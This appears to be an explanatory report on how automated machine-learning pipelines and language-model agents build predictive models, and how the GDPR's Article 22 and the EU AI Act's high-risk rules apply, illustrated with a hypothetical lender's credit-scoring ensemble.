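# Transparency and explanation duties for automatically built machine learning models under the GDPR and the EU AI Act

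## How automated pipelines build models and what the two laws regulate

Automated machine learning (AutoML) software builds predictive models, work that data scientists otherwise do by hand. Given a table of past cases, the software tries many designs and keeps the one that predicts best. Such automated pipelines have been in common use for some years. *AMLB* (Gijsbers, Bueno and colleagues, 2022), a benchmark of nine AutoML tools, cites a survey in which 69% of 307 practitioners used automated model selection and tuning at least in part.

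When an organisation uses the resulting model to score borrowers, job applicants or benefit claimants, two European Union laws apply. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people rights over data about them. The Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act) regulates AI systems as products, with heavier duties where the risk to people is greater. Both can require an organisation to explain how its model works. This is harder than usual when an automated search chose the design, because no employee had a reason for most of the design choices.

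A hypothetical lender holds records of 60,000 past loans. Each record lists the income, debts and type of employment the borrower stated when applying, and whether the borrower later defaulted. The lender gives this table to an automated pipeline and lets it run for four hours. The pipeline tries 200 candidate models and keeps 12 as an ensemble, which combines their outputs into one prediction. The ensemble predicts each new applicant's risk of default, and the lender's system refuses everyone whose predicted risk is 0.25 or more.

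### From loan records to a model

The pipeline starts by preparing the data. Most learning algorithms need complete rows of numbers, but loan records contain gaps and words. The software therefore fills in missing values, turns categories such as "self-employed" into columns of zeros and ones, and sometimes rescales or drops columns. These changes can affect how an applicant is assessed. For example, if the pipeline replaces a blank income with the median, every later step treats that person as a median earner.

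Next comes the model family. A logistic regression multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. A boosted-tree model adds up hundreds of small decision trees, each trained on the errors that the earlier trees left. Every family has hyperparameters, settings that must be in place before training starts, such as the number of trees and the depth of each. Researchers long treated the choice of family and the tuning of its settings as separate problems. Thornton, Hutter and colleagues (2012), in *Auto-WEKA*, joined them by treating the choice of algorithm as one more setting, and their tool searched 39 classification algorithms at once. In their notation the task is to find

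$$A^*_{\lambda^*} \in \operatorname*{argmin}_{A^{(j)} \in \mathcal{A},\ \lambda \in \Lambda^{(j)}} \ \frac{1}{k} \sum_{i=1}^{k} \mathcal{L}\left(A^{(j)}_{\lambda},\ D^{(i)}_{\text{train}},\ D^{(i)}_{\text{valid}}\right)$$

The formula is easiest to read from the inside out:

- $A^{(j)}_{\lambda}$ is one candidate: algorithm number $j$ from the permitted set $\mathcal{A}$, run with settings $\lambda$. The settings come from $\Lambda^{(j)}$, the range of settings that this algorithm accepts.
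- $D^{(i)}_{\text{train}}$ is the data from which the candidate learns in round $i$, and $D^{(i)}_{\text{valid}}$ is the data on which the software then tests it.
- $\mathcal{L}$ is the loss, a number for how badly the candidate predicts in that test.
- The sum divided by $k$ is the average loss over $k$ rounds, and "argmin" picks out the algorithm and settings that make this average smallest. The winner is $A^*_{\lambda^*}$.

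The symbol $\in$ ("is one of") stands where one might expect an equals sign, since several candidates can tie for the lowest loss.

The $k$ rounds are known as cross-validation. A model that had only memorised its training data would look perfect on that data, so the software has to test each candidate on cases not used to train it. With $k = 5$, the software would split the lender's 60,000 loans into five blocks of 12,000, train on four, test on the fifth, and repeat until each block had been used once for testing. For 200 candidates, that means up to 1,000 rounds of training in four hours.

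Two hundred is still a tiny sample of the possible combinations, so the order in which the software tries them matters. Auto-WEKA uses Bayesian optimisation. It maintains a statistical model of how the loss depends on the settings, uses it to pick the next candidate, trains that candidate, and updates the statistical model with the result. A common rule for picking is expected improvement. If $c_{\min}$ is the lowest loss so far and $c(\lambda)$ is the loss of a new candidate, the improvement is $\max\{c_{\min} - c(\lambda),\, 0\}$. Lowering the loss from 0.221 to 0.219 is an improvement of 0.002, and a higher loss counts as zero. Because $c(\lambda)$ is unknown before training, the software averages the improvement over the values that its statistical model allows, which favours both candidates that look promising and candidates about which little is known. One of the two optimisers that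 Thornton and colleagues used also picks every second candidate at random, in case the statistical model is misleading.

When the time runs out, most tools combine the better candidates. A common method starts with the best one and then repeatedly adds whichever candidate most improves the combined score. The same candidate can be added more than once, and one added three times gets triple weight. On the leaderboard of *TabArena* (2025), a benchmark for predictions from tables, the top three models would all have fallen behind the fourth without this step. Combining candidates also means more computation for every prediction and a final model with many parts.

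Some tools depart from this pattern in ways that affect how easily their models can be explained. AutoGluon trains a preset list of models in layers instead of searching over settings. Models in the second layer receive the original data and the first layer's predictions, and a final layer combines their outputs. An applicant's income, for example, enters the second layer both directly and through the first layer's predictions, so its influence is hard to trace. *AutoGluon-Tabular* (Erickson, Mueller and colleagues, 2020) reported that a single line of code starts the process, and that after four hours of training AutoGluon beat 99% of the participants in two contests on Kaggle, a website for data-science competitions. The designers of LightAutoML, a tool made for financial services, limited it to linear models and boosted trees to make predictions quick and interpretable.

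### What the lender's scores mean

The invented lender ranks candidates by AUC, short for area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The quantity has a plain meaning. Pick at random one past borrower who defaulted and one who repaid: the AUC is the probability that the model gives the defaulter the higher risk. A coin toss scores 0.5 and a perfect ordering scores 1. (To fit the formula above, the loss is 1 minus the AUC.)

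The lender's ensemble has an AUC of 0.781, compared with 0.779 for the best single boosted-tree model and 0.772 for a simple additive model, which adds up a separate contribution from each input. In 1,000 such pairs of borrowers, the ensemble therefore puts about 781 in the right order, about nine more than the additive model. A loan officer could read the additive model's contributions off a sheet of paper, but could not do this with the ensemble's 12 combined models.

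AUC also depends only on the order of the predicted risks, not on their size. If the lender halved every predicted risk, the AUC would stay at 0.781, but an applicant at 0.40 would drop to 0.20 and get the loan. A cut-off of 0.25 works as intended only if the predictions are calibrated, meaning that about one in four applicants with a predicted risk of 0.25 defaults. A pipeline can therefore select the model with the highest AUC and still accept or refuse applicants at the wrong level of risk. Gijsbers and colleagues note that most AutoML tools did not offer calibration out of the box.

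### What people decide and what the search leaves behind

People still make several choices that have large effects. Someone at the lender defines the target, such as 30 or 90 days overdue within one or three years. Someone selects the data, which can show outcomes only for past borrowers because applicants the lender refused have no repayment record. People also set the metric, the time budget and usually the list of permitted algorithms. Finally, a person chooses the cut-off of 0.25 at which refusal begins. The search does not set it, because AUC involves no cut-off.

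The search determines nearly everything in between: how to fill in missing values, which model families and settings to use, which 12 candidates enter the ensemble, and how much weight each gets.

The search leaves a log of every candidate model with its settings and score. In the procedure that Thornton and colleagues describe, each turn of the loop stores the settings and their loss, and at the end the software returns the settings with the lowest loss. The lender's log would have 200 rows, one of which might be "boosted trees, 400 trees, depth 6, AUC 0.779". The row would not show why a depth of 6 did better than 5, or whether the model relies on an input that the lender would rather not use. The software may have tried a candidate by chance, whereas an auditor can ask a human modeller for the reasons behind a choice, even if those reasons turn out to be poor.

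Available tools have done little to fill the gap. In the doctoral thesis *Designing for Ethical AI*, Narayanan (2025) tested eight of them, including AutoGluon and DataRobot, on hiring data. Most showed final metrics without explaining what caused the bias they measured, and users often could not trace what had been done about fairness. The thesis examined fairness features rather than documentation as a whole, but an earlier review also identified transparency problems. In *A Multivocal Literature Review on the Benefits and Limitations*, Azevedo, Quaranta and colleagues (2024) drew on 162 academic and trade sources and listed barriers to transparency among 25 limitations of AutoML. They concluded that the tools extended the expertise of skilled users but did not replace it.

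### Pipelines that language models write

That conclusion is becoming outdated, because a newer kind of automated pipeline has no fixed menu of algorithms. Instead, an agent (a large language model that can write code, run it and read the output) writes the whole pipeline as a program and keeps revising it. *MLExpert* (Du, Shi and colleagues, 2026) defines the job by a task description, the data, a metric and a time limit, so people supply much the same things as before. But each candidate pipeline now covers everything from cleaning the data to the final prediction. In the paper's tests on 22 past Kaggle competitions, with 12 hours for each, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did well enough for a medal in 77.3% of them.

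Brilliantov, Hernández-Cano and Abbé (2026), in *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need*, traced how such agents search. The agent first builds one working pipeline, then spends most of the run patching the code, much as an older tool would vary settings. Towards the end it turns increasingly to ensembling. One plain session with the open-weight model GLM 5.2 earned medals in 62.5% of competitions, against 47.1% for the best of four specialised agent systems with the same model and time. Elaborate supporting software therefore added nothing, and an organisation that wants to build models this way needs little beyond a capable language model and a computer.

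For data like the lender's, the evidence is more mixed. *TabFM-Auto* (Fu, Su and colleagues, 2026) compared methods on TabArena's 51 datasets using Elo ratings, which summarise wins and losses between pairs of methods. An agent that was free to train any model scored 1469, slightly below a four-hour run of AutoGluon 1.3 (1490) and well below the later version 1.5 (1668). The same agent scored 1980 when it used a fixed tabular foundation model as the predictor and only wrote the surrounding code for cleaning, new features and calibration. A tabular foundation model is a network that has learned from artificial tables and makes predictions on a new table without further training. The free agent ran on only one language model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, and a stronger one might close the gap. On industrial maintenance data, agents did better than AutoML. *Moving Generality from Model to Modeler* (Chen,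 Zeng and Barros, 2026) gave agents two hours per task on 24 datasets, and AutoML reached less than half the best agent's score. Those data come from bearings, batteries and engines, though, and are quite different from a table of loans.

The features that agents invent matter most for anyone who must later explain a decision. In one dataset that Fu and colleagues used, which covered employees' requests for access to company resources, the agent added 53 columns, such as the number of distinct resources linked to each manager. The error (1 minus the AUC) fell from 0.142 to 0.106. The agent computed these counts over the training and test rows together, so the values for one person depended on who else was in the table. If a lender's agent did the same, an applicant's score would depend partly on who else had applied in the same batch, and nobody could tell that from the application form.

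An agent leaves a fuller record than a classical search. Du and colleagues' system stores the code, execution logs and parent of every candidate, and Fu and colleagues describe their final pipelines as short, readable programs. A reader can see what such a program does to an applicant's data. But the agent kept the program because its score improved, and the agent's notes on why it tried something are not evidence that the pattern the program uses holds among borrowers.

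Results are also hard to repeat. In maintenance tests by Chen and colleagues, complete re-runs changed an agent's average score across all datasets by at most 1.2 points on a 100-point scale, but two runs of the same agent could differ by more than 30 points on a single dataset. A lender has only one dataset, so it is exposed to the larger variation. Nearly one in ten runs of the strongest agent produced a predictor worse than an untuned baseline.

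*Agentic Search Spaces for Tabular Machine Learning* (2026) combines an agent with a conventional search. The agent writes alternative components for a given model, and the search then tries combinations of them on each dataset. The agent can write the components once, without access to the data. A lender could therefore keep its loan records away from the language model, and its search log would again consist of settings and scores.

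### Automatic building and automatic deciding

Discussions of these laws often confuse automated model building with automated decision-making, but either can occur without the other. A lender's pipeline can build an ensemble automatically while a loan officer still makes each decision, weighing the predicted risk alongside the payslips and the applicant's account of a missed payment. A statistician can also write a ten-line scorecard by hand, which a web form then applies to refuse people without human review.

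Article 22 of the GDPR covers decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. It can apply however the model was built, whether as a statistician's scorecard or an ensemble of 12 models. Courts and regulators have had to work out how much a loan officer must contribute before a decision is no longer "solely" automated.

Automatic building affects what the organisation can say once a duty to explain applies. The statistician can explain why the scorecard includes existing debts and why they carry the weight they do, while the lender with the ensemble has 200 rows of scores. Building a model is also a use of personal data in its own right. The 60,000 past borrowers whose records trained the ensemble are mostly different people from the current applicants, and the GDPR protects both groups.

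The invented lender does both things automatically. A search built its model, and its system refuses applicants at 0.25 without anyone reading the file.

### The two laws and the roles they assign

The GDPR regulates the processing of personal data and places its duties on the controller, the person or organisation that decides why and how to process the data. The lender is the controller for both the old loan records and the new applications. If the people in those records and applications ask, it must tell them what data it holds about them and how it reached certain decisions.

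The AI Act regulates AI systems according to their purpose, and its duties increase with the risk. The recitals of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) restate the Act's aims, which include a working internal market and a high level of protection for health, safety and fundamental rights. The Act bans some practices outright, and most of its detailed obligations apply to high-risk AI systems, which include many systems for credit scoring and hiring. Regulation 2026/1744, known as the AI Omnibus, amended the Act in July 2026. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that the amendment deferred the obligations for many of these uses.

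The European Commission's *Article 3* page defines an AI system as a machine-based system that "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs" such as predictions or decisions. The lender's ensemble fits this definition whether a person or a search chose its design. The Act also defines terms for the data in the search formula. Training data are used to fit the parameters that a model learns. Validation data are used to evaluate the trained system and tune the settings it does not learn, as the held-out blocks are in cross-validation. Testing data are used for an independent evaluation before the system goes into use. The best of 200 validation scores is partly due to luck, so the lender cannot count it as an independent test.

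The Act assigns its duties mainly to providers and deployers. A provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and markets it or puts it into service under its own name or trademark. Putting a system into service includes supplying it for one's own use, so a company can be a provider without selling anything. A deployer uses an AI system under its own authority in a professional setting. A lender that builds a model with an in-house pipeline and uses it to score its own applicants is both a provider and a deployer under the Act, and also a controller under the GDPR.

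If the lender instead bought a finished scoring system that a software company sells under its own name, the software company would be the provider, and the lender would still be the deployer and the controller of its applicants' data. The lender's staff would then have to answer refused applicants, while the software company's staff would have run the search and would hold its log. If the lender paid a consultancy to build a system and put it into service under the lender's own name, the lender would be the provider even though none of its staff had run the pipeline.

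## Deciding whether the GDPR's rules on automated decisions apply

The hypothetical lender's system refuses applicants without anyone reading their files, so the lender has to check it against Article 22 of the GDPR, which gives people a right not to be subject to certain automated decisions.

Although Article 22 of the GDPR is worded as a right, it prohibits certain automated decisions in principle, whether or not anyone objects. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), which has the final say on what EU law means, held this in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually known as the SCHUFA judgment. A controller therefore has to work out in advance whether the prohibition covers its system. It does so only if there is a decision, the decision is based solely on automated processing, and its effects on the person are legal or similarly significant. When all three conditions hold, the controller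 needs an exception, which can come from a contract, a law or the person's explicit consent.

Neither these tests nor the GDPR's definition of profiling depends on how the organisation built its model. Profiling is any automated processing that uses personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, such as their economic situation or reliability. The lender's search makes no decisions about the past borrowers whose records it uses, so Article 22 does not apply to the search itself.

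How the model was built becomes relevant once the organisation uses it on people. Recital 71, one of the explanatory paragraphs that precede the GDPR's articles, calls for appropriate mathematical or statistical procedures in profiling, and for measures to correct inaccurate data, reduce errors and prevent discrimination.

### When a score is itself the decision

SCHUFA is a private German company that sells information about people's creditworthiness. It places a person in a group with similar characteristics and assumes that the person will behave as the others did. The resulting score is the probability that the person will, for instance, repay a loan.

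A woman identified in court papers as OQ applied for a loan, and the lender turned her down after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA to disclose the data it held about her and to erase entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in broad terms, but withheld the inputs and their weights as trade secrets. It added that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions. OQ complained to the data protection authority of the state of Hesse in October 2018, which rejected the complaint in June 2020. She appealed to the administrative court in Wiesbaden, which asked the CJEU whether producing a score can itself be an automated decision.

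On 7 December 2023 the CJEU ruled that calculating a credit score can itself be an automated decision if the third party who receives the score "draws strongly" on it. The GDPR does not define "decision", and the court read the word broadly enough to include the result of a calculation. It pointed to recital 71, which gives as examples the automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruiting without human intervention. The court found that the score rested solely on automated processing because calculating it was plainly profiling. To find that the score significantly affected applicants, it relied on the Wiesbaden court's finding that the bank refused the loan in almost all cases when the score was too low.

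The outcome depends heavily on the finding that banks relied strongly on the score, as Verfassungsblog (2023) pointed out. If banks treated the score as one consideration among several, calculating it might not count as a decision. The judges set no percentage at which reliance becomes strong, so the judgment's only benchmark is "almost all cases".

The CJEU also had a practical reason for its broad reading. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain the logic of the score to OQ, even though it knows how it calculated the score. The bank might owe her an explanation, but would generally not have the information. She would get an explanation from neither, and firms could avoid Article 22 by splitting the work between them.

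Boardman explains in *CJEU confirms preparatory acts can be automated individual decisions* that the duty to comply with Article 22 can now fall on the credit agency as well as the lender, even if the agency only supplies scores. Whether the agency has that duty depends on how its customers use the scores, so it needs to find out. A clause in the sales contract stating that scores are "for information only" would be a weak defence if customers refuse nearly everyone below a certain score.

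The agency also needs an exception, and the contract exception fits badly because the applicant usually has no contract with the agency. Article 22 refers to a contract with "a data controller", though, which leaves room to argue that a contract with the bank is enough. National law can also provide an exception, but the Wiesbaden court seriously doubted that the German provision on scoring could authorise SCHUFA's activity, because it regulated the use of scores and not their production. The CJEU added that a national law may not authorise profiling that breaches the GDPR's general principles or has none of its lawful grounds.

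If a software company sells the lender a finished model and the lender runs it on its own computers, the lender calculates the scores, so the reasoning in the SCHUFA judgment suggests that the lender makes the automated decision. If the company instead runs the model as a service and sends back a score for each applicant, its role looks more like SCHUFA's, though it may be acting only on the lender's instructions. Which role the company has would depend on the contracts and the actual flow of data.

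### When a person's involvement counts

Many organisations put an employee between the model and the outcome, hoping that the decision is then no longer "solely" automated. *CJEU’s first ruling on Article 22 GDPR*, a note by the London barristers' chambers Cloisters, observed that lawyers have long worried about what "solely" requires. SCHUFA offers little help, because no person took part in calculating OQ's score and anything the bank's staff did came afterwards.

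Regulators and national courts have gone further. The Future of Privacy Forum's *GDPR and the AI Act interplay*, which draws on the think tank's 2022 survey of case law, concludes that having a person with the power and competence to take the final decision may not be enough to keep a decision outside these rules. The people who decide also need clear instructions or training on when to follow the system's recommendation, and why. Without such guidance, staff easily fall into automation bias, the habit of accepting a computer's output because it came from a computer. The examples include a Portuguese regulator's decision on exam-monitoring software at a university, and court cases about Dutch gun-permit applicants and Austrian jobseekers.

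Suppose the lender now sends every file with a predicted risk of 0.25 or more to a loan officer. If the officer is not allowed to approve a loan against the model's prediction, the officer's involvement is not meaningful. The same is true if the officer sees only a predicted risk of 0.31 and a button marked "confirm". To contribute something, the officer needs to see the payslips and the applicant's own account, and to know where the model tends to go wrong. For example, an officer who knows that the pipeline fills in blank incomes can spot a file in which the prediction is based partly on an income the applicant never stated.

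Workload can also indicate whether an officer is really reviewing the cases. An officer who handles 160 such files in an eight-hour day has three minutes for each, which is too little to check much. If the officer approves only 6 of 3,200 files flagged by the model in a month, the lender will struggle to show that anyone is weighing the cases. However, a low rate of disagreement does not prove that the review is inadequate, because a good model may mostly flag people whom any careful officer would refuse.

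The lender could run a small test to find out which of the two explanations is right, by giving officers a random sample of the flagged files without the predicted risk and comparing their decisions with the usual ones. If they approve 15 in 100 without the predicted risk but almost none with it, the predicted risk is determining the outcome. The lender should also keep the officers' written reasons, since the GDPR requires a controller to be able to show that it complies.

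It is still unclear whether the CJEU's reasoning about SCHUFA extends to lenders that calculate their own scores. An officer who almost always follows the ensemble "draws strongly" on its output, much as the bank did with SCHUFA's score, so the predicted risk might itself be the decision. But the CJEU was concerned with a three-party arrangement in which the applicant could get an explanation from neither firm, whereas a lender with an in-house model holds all the information itself. If an officer nearly always confirms the model's output, the safer course is to treat the decision as if no officer were involved.

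Neither an appeal to a member of staff after an automatic refusal nor oversight built into the software takes a decision outside Article 22, though organisations sometimes rely on them. By the time of an appeal, the refusal has already had its effect, and the GDPR treats human intervention at that stage as a safeguard for automated decisions. On built-in oversight, the Future of Privacy Forum noted, when the AI Act was still a proposal, that the proposed rules required providers to make human oversight possible, which does not ensure that the user's staff exercise it.

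### Which effects are serious enough

Refusing a loan clearly has a significant enough effect, since recital 71 gives automatic credit refusal as an example. Smaller consequences are harder to judge. In disputes between drivers and the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola, the Amsterdam district court considered how sensitive the data were, whether the effects were temporary or final, how they influenced the drivers' conduct or choices, and how serious the financial loss could be.

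In an Austrian case, the consumer association VKI sued the online shop Universal Versand, which uses credit ratings to automatically refuse some customers payment methods such as instalments or "buy now, pay later". MLex's *EU judges to weigh if online payment refusals on credit scores breach* (2025) reported in November 2025 that the CJEU has to clarify whether such a refusal is automated decision-making under the GDPR (case C-568/25). A shop with a similar checkout would need to check whether the court has since ruled.

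Both sides have a plausible argument. A customer refused instalments can still buy the washing machine by paying at once, and may find credit elsewhere, so the effect seems milder than that of a refused loan. But someone who cannot pay the full price today loses the purchase. A ruling for VKI would also make Article 22 apply to a great many checkouts, where a credit check takes a fraction of a second and no employee could realistically review each result.

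### The three exceptions and their conditions

An organisation may take a decision that meets all these tests if one of three exceptions applies: the decision is necessary to enter into or perform a contract with the person, EU or national law authorises it and also protects the person's rights, or the person has given explicit consent.

Most lenders would like to use the contract exception, but it is hard to say when an automated decision is "necessary". A lender can argue that it receives thousands of applications, promises an answer within minutes and could not offer such loans if staff read every file. A critic would reply that banks granted loans long before they had computers, so automated decisions are convenient but not necessary. On this reading, the exception would almost never apply, because a person could in principle make nearly any of these decisions.

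Relying on consent avoids that argument, but under the GDPR people must be free to refuse. Courts and regulators have also set strict conditions for valid consent to automated decisions, according to the Future of Privacy Forum. A box that every applicant must tick to get a loan is unlikely to meet them. The lender would do better to offer a real alternative, such as an assessment by a loan officer on the same terms, even if it takes a few days longer.

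Whether the lender relies on contract or consent, it must at least let applicants obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. Recital 71 adds a right to an explanation of the decision, but Article 22 does not mention one, and much of the dispute over a "right to explanation" began with that difference. The lender must also provide meaningful information about the logic involved and the likely consequences. The CJEU explained what this duty requires in its later Dun & Bradstreet judgment.

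The GDPR also restricts automated decisions based on sensitive data, including data that reveal a person's health, ethnic origin or religion. Such decisions require suitable safeguards and either explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest. An automated pipeline can start using sensitive data without anyone choosing to. For example, if the lender added bank statements to its loan records, an agent searching for useful features might create a column that counts payments to clinics, which could well be health data.

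### The proposal to rewrite Article 22

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changing Article 22 as part of the data omnibus, a package of amendments to the GDPR and other data laws. The Council of the EU's *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026), a draft of 22 June, gives the Commission's wording and the changes national governments wanted. The Commission would have replaced the person's right with a statement of when a controller may make decisions solely by automated means. It would also have settled the argument about necessity by applying the contract exception even if a person could have made the decision.

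The Commission's stated reason was legal certainty. The lender in the example would benefit directly, because the critic's reply about loan officers would no longer work. The objection is that the word "necessary" would then exclude very little. If the possibility of a human decision never counts against necessity, it is hard to think of an automated decision about a contract that would fail the test.

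Replacing the right with a list of permitted cases would probably have mattered less, because both versions forbid automated decisions outside the exceptions and the CJEU already reads the current text as a prohibition. Still, EDRi, a network of digital-rights organisations, counted the design of Article 22 among the "core structural elements" of the GDPR. In its *Assessment of the first draft* (March 2026), EDRi welcomed a draft from the Council, where national governments negotiate, that appeared to drop the change.

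In April the Council Presidency, the government that chairs the negotiations, brought back the removed amendment in a weaker form. According to the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), a note that accompanied the new draft, several governments had asked for a text that kept the right, the prohibition and the limited exceptions. The note places the clarification about contracts in a recital, under which an automated decision can be necessary for a contract even if the decision could be made another way. The Presidency defended this cautious approach in the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital)* (2026), a note of 11 June, arguing that simplification should not substantively revise the GDPR's core principles.

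The June draft kept this solution. Under its recital, controllers should also choose the less intrusive option when several automated methods are equally effective. This could matter to a lender with an automated pipeline, since a search over 200 candidate models may well find two that are equally accurate, one of which uses less personal data.

Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026), which favoured a bolder reform, criticised the Council's drafts for cutting the binding text, expanding the recitals and leaving more to the regulators whose strict readings had made reform necessary. The Council's treatment of Article 22 fits that description. A recital helps judges interpret an article but cannot override it, so the lender would gain a good argument instead of the binding rule the Commission had proposed.

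The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced on 21 October that the Council had agreed its negotiating position. Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, judged that the position would make most uses of data easier, often at the expense of data protection. White's summary, *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, covers the definition of personal data, AI training and cookies but does not mention Article 22. Governments may have changed the June wording before they agreed. White reported on 22 October that talks between the institutions could begin once the European Parliament had settled its own position. Government leaders had called in March for agreement on all pending omnibus packages by the end of 2026. The existing Article 22 applies until a final text takes effect.

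### The lender with and without a loan officer

The table shows how the current rules apply to three ways the lender could handle applicants with a predicted risk of 0.25 or more. The model is the same in all three.

| | Nobody reads the file | An officer confirms refusals in bulk | An officer reassesses each file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is there a decision? | Yes, the refusal | Yes, the refusal | Yes, the refusal |
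| Is it solely automated? | Yes | Probably | No |
| Is the effect significant? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Does Article 22 apply? | Yes | Probably | No |
| Does the lender need an exception? | Yes | It should assume so | No |

The lender could also reassess only the doubtful cases, say those between 0.25 and 0.35, and let the system refuse everyone above 0.35. Article 22 would still cover those people. Averaging human involvement across all applicants would not change this, because the article protects each person against the decision made about them.

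Automatic approvals can also fall under Article 22, because its wording is not limited to unfavourable decisions. If the system automatically accepts everyone who scores below 0.25, it creates loan contracts, which have legal effects. Few people will complain about getting a loan, but some may object to the amount or the interest rate if the system sets those too. A lender that assigns officers only to the refusals should therefore still identify an exception for the approvals.

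### What the GDPR requires outside Article 22

If an officer reassesses every file, the prohibition does not apply to the lender, but the rest of the GDPR does. The lender still needs a lawful ground for using the data, such as a contract or a legitimate interest that the applicant's own interests do not override. It must treat people fairly and openly, use only the data it needs, and keep those data accurate. It must also be able to prove all this, which the GDPR calls accountability. These duties apply to new applications, to the old loan records used for training and validation, and to predictions that relate to an identifiable person.

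The lender has reasons of fairness and accuracy to examine its model even when an officer makes every decision. If the ensemble systematically overestimates the risk of self-employed applicants, more of their applications reach the officer with a warning. The lender should know this and be able to show how it responded. When the risk to people's rights is high, the lender must also carry out a data protection impact assessment (a written analysis of the risks and the measures against them) before it starts processing the data.

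The duty to explain the model is narrower, however, when a decision falls outside Article 22. Applicants can still ask for their data and the purposes for which the lender uses them. But the GDPR guarantees meaningful information about the logic "at least" for decisions that fall under Article 22. That wording allows a wider duty, but the Future of Privacy Forum found that regulators and courts have generally applied the detailed requirement only to those decisions. An applicant whom the officer refuses after looking at a predicted risk of 0.31 may therefore learn less about the ensemble than one whom the system refuses automatically, even if the officer relied heavily on that number.

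## Deciding whether the AI Act's high-risk duties apply, to whom and from when

If a loan officer reassesses every file, the lender's refusals can fall outside Article 22 of the GDPR. This review does not affect whether the system is high-risk under the AI Act, which depends on the system's intended purpose. The ensemble in the lender example has the same purpose whether an officer studies each file, confirms refusals in bulk or never sees them.

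The most detailed official account of the tests is the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published on 19 May. The Commission reasons that a provider cannot avoid the high-risk classification by adding a human reviewer, such as a loan officer, because the Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems. The draft is not binding. The Commission took comments until 23 July and, according to EU AI Regulation Decoded's *Draft high-risk guidelines* (2026), planned to adopt a final text by the end of the year. No final version seems to have appeared by early December, so an organisation that classifies its model now has to work from the draft.

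### An AI system with a listed purpose

Only an AI system can be high-risk, and Recital 12 of the Act excludes software that only carries out rules written entirely by people. A credit manager's fixed rule to refuse anyone whose debts exceed 40% of income would therefore fall outside the AI Act, although Article 22 of the GDPR could still cover the refusals. A statistician's scorecard is harder to classify if a computer fitted its weights to old loans. The lender's ensemble is almost certainly an AI system, because nobody at the lender wrote the rules it applies.

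The system must also have a purpose on the list in Annex III. The annex names eight areas, such as employment, education and essential services, and lists particular uses within each. They include recruiting or selecting people, evaluating whether someone is eligible for essential public benefits, and evaluating people's creditworthiness or giving them a credit score. The list is closed, though the Commission can amend it under certain conditions. Reed Smith's *EU AI Act next level applies as of 2 August 2026* notes that the AI Omnibus left its substance unchanged. (A separate route to high-risk status covers AI in regulated products such as lifts and medical devices.)

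The European Commission reads the credit entry broadly in most respects. Creditworthiness means a person's ability and willingness to pay, and a credit score can be a number, such as a predicted default risk of 0.31, a ranking or a label. A credit agency's AI system falls under the entry even when another firm makes the decision, so an agency in SCHUFA's position could not avoid the high-risk category by arguing that the banks decide.

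Whether a system is high-risk depends on its purpose, not the technique used to build it. The lender could run much the same search to value houses offered as security, monitor existing loans or detect forged payslips, and the Commission would treat none of these as credit scoring. A tool that only sets interest rates is not high-risk either, even if it takes a credit score as an input, but a single system that both scores applicants and sets their rates is. Some banks use one model to score applicants and to calculate the capital they must hold against losses. The Commission would class that model as high-risk, but not a separate model used only to calculate capital.

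The Commission's draft excludes travel loans and premium credit cards from the high-risk category because Annex III concerns essential services. A provider who relies on this must show that the system is solely for such products, so a lender could not claim the exclusion for a model that scores every kind of loan. The exclusion is open to challenge because the entry on credit scoring names only one exception, for detecting financial fraud. The Commission relies on that point when it refuses a wider exception for banks' capital models, and a court could apply the same reasoning to travel loans.

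Annex III covers credit scoring only when it evaluates natural persons. The Commission counts sole traders as natural persons, but would not count a system as evaluating a person if it uses only business data. The lender's table contains each applicant's own income and debts, so Annex III covers the lender's model.

### Why the exemption fails for a model that scores people

Article 6(3) lets a provider exempt a listed system that does not materially influence decisions. At least one of four conditions must hold:

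- The system performs a narrow procedural task, such as sorting documents into fixed categories.
- It improves the result of work that a person has already completed.
- It detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing the completed human assessment unless a person properly reviews it.
- It prepares the ground for an assessment, for instance by indexing files.

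The Commission does not treat a system's output as merely preparatory if it is a specific recommendation or evaluation of the case. General background for the loan officers may count as preparation, but the lender's ensemble gives them an evaluation of the individual applicant, such as a risk of 0.31. Scoring is also not a narrow procedural task, since the Commission treats scoring and ranking as judgements about the data.

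A system that meets one of the conditions still loses the exemption if it profiles people. Predicting whether an applicant will repay is profiling under the GDPR's definition, which the Act uses. Sorting people by age or height may not be profiling, because it can be done without predicting or judging anything about them. The rule also protects people other than applicants. In one of the Commission's examples, an employer uses AI to spot departures from its usual hiring decisions. The system might have qualified for the exemption, but it is high-risk because it also evaluates the recruiters' personal characteristics.

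Splitting the software into parts does not avoid the high-risk duties, because the Commission assesses components together when their joint output materially influences an individual decision. The lender's 12 models and the step that fills in missing incomes therefore form one system. A tool that files payslips into folders could remain exempt if it is separate from that system. If the tool also read the income from each payslip and passed that figure to the models, it would help produce the score, and the lender should treat it as part of the high-risk system.

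The exemption is more useful for tools around the decision than for the model that informs it. In a benefits office, the Commission would exempt a chatbot that looks up a claimant's age for a case handler who checks the answer. It would not exempt a chatbot that answers legal questions about the claimant's eligibility, or a system that flags claims for fraud investigation. Unlike the credit entry, the entry on public benefits has no exception for detecting fraud.

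Providers decide for themselves whether a system qualifies for the exemption. Those who claim it must write down the system's purpose, why Annex III covers it, which condition it meets and why it does not profile anyone, and must register the system in an EU database. In the AI Omnibus, the EU shortened the registration entry but kept both duties. Authorities can ask for the written assessment and can fine a provider who misclassified a system to avoid the rules.

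### Who is responsible for a model that software designed

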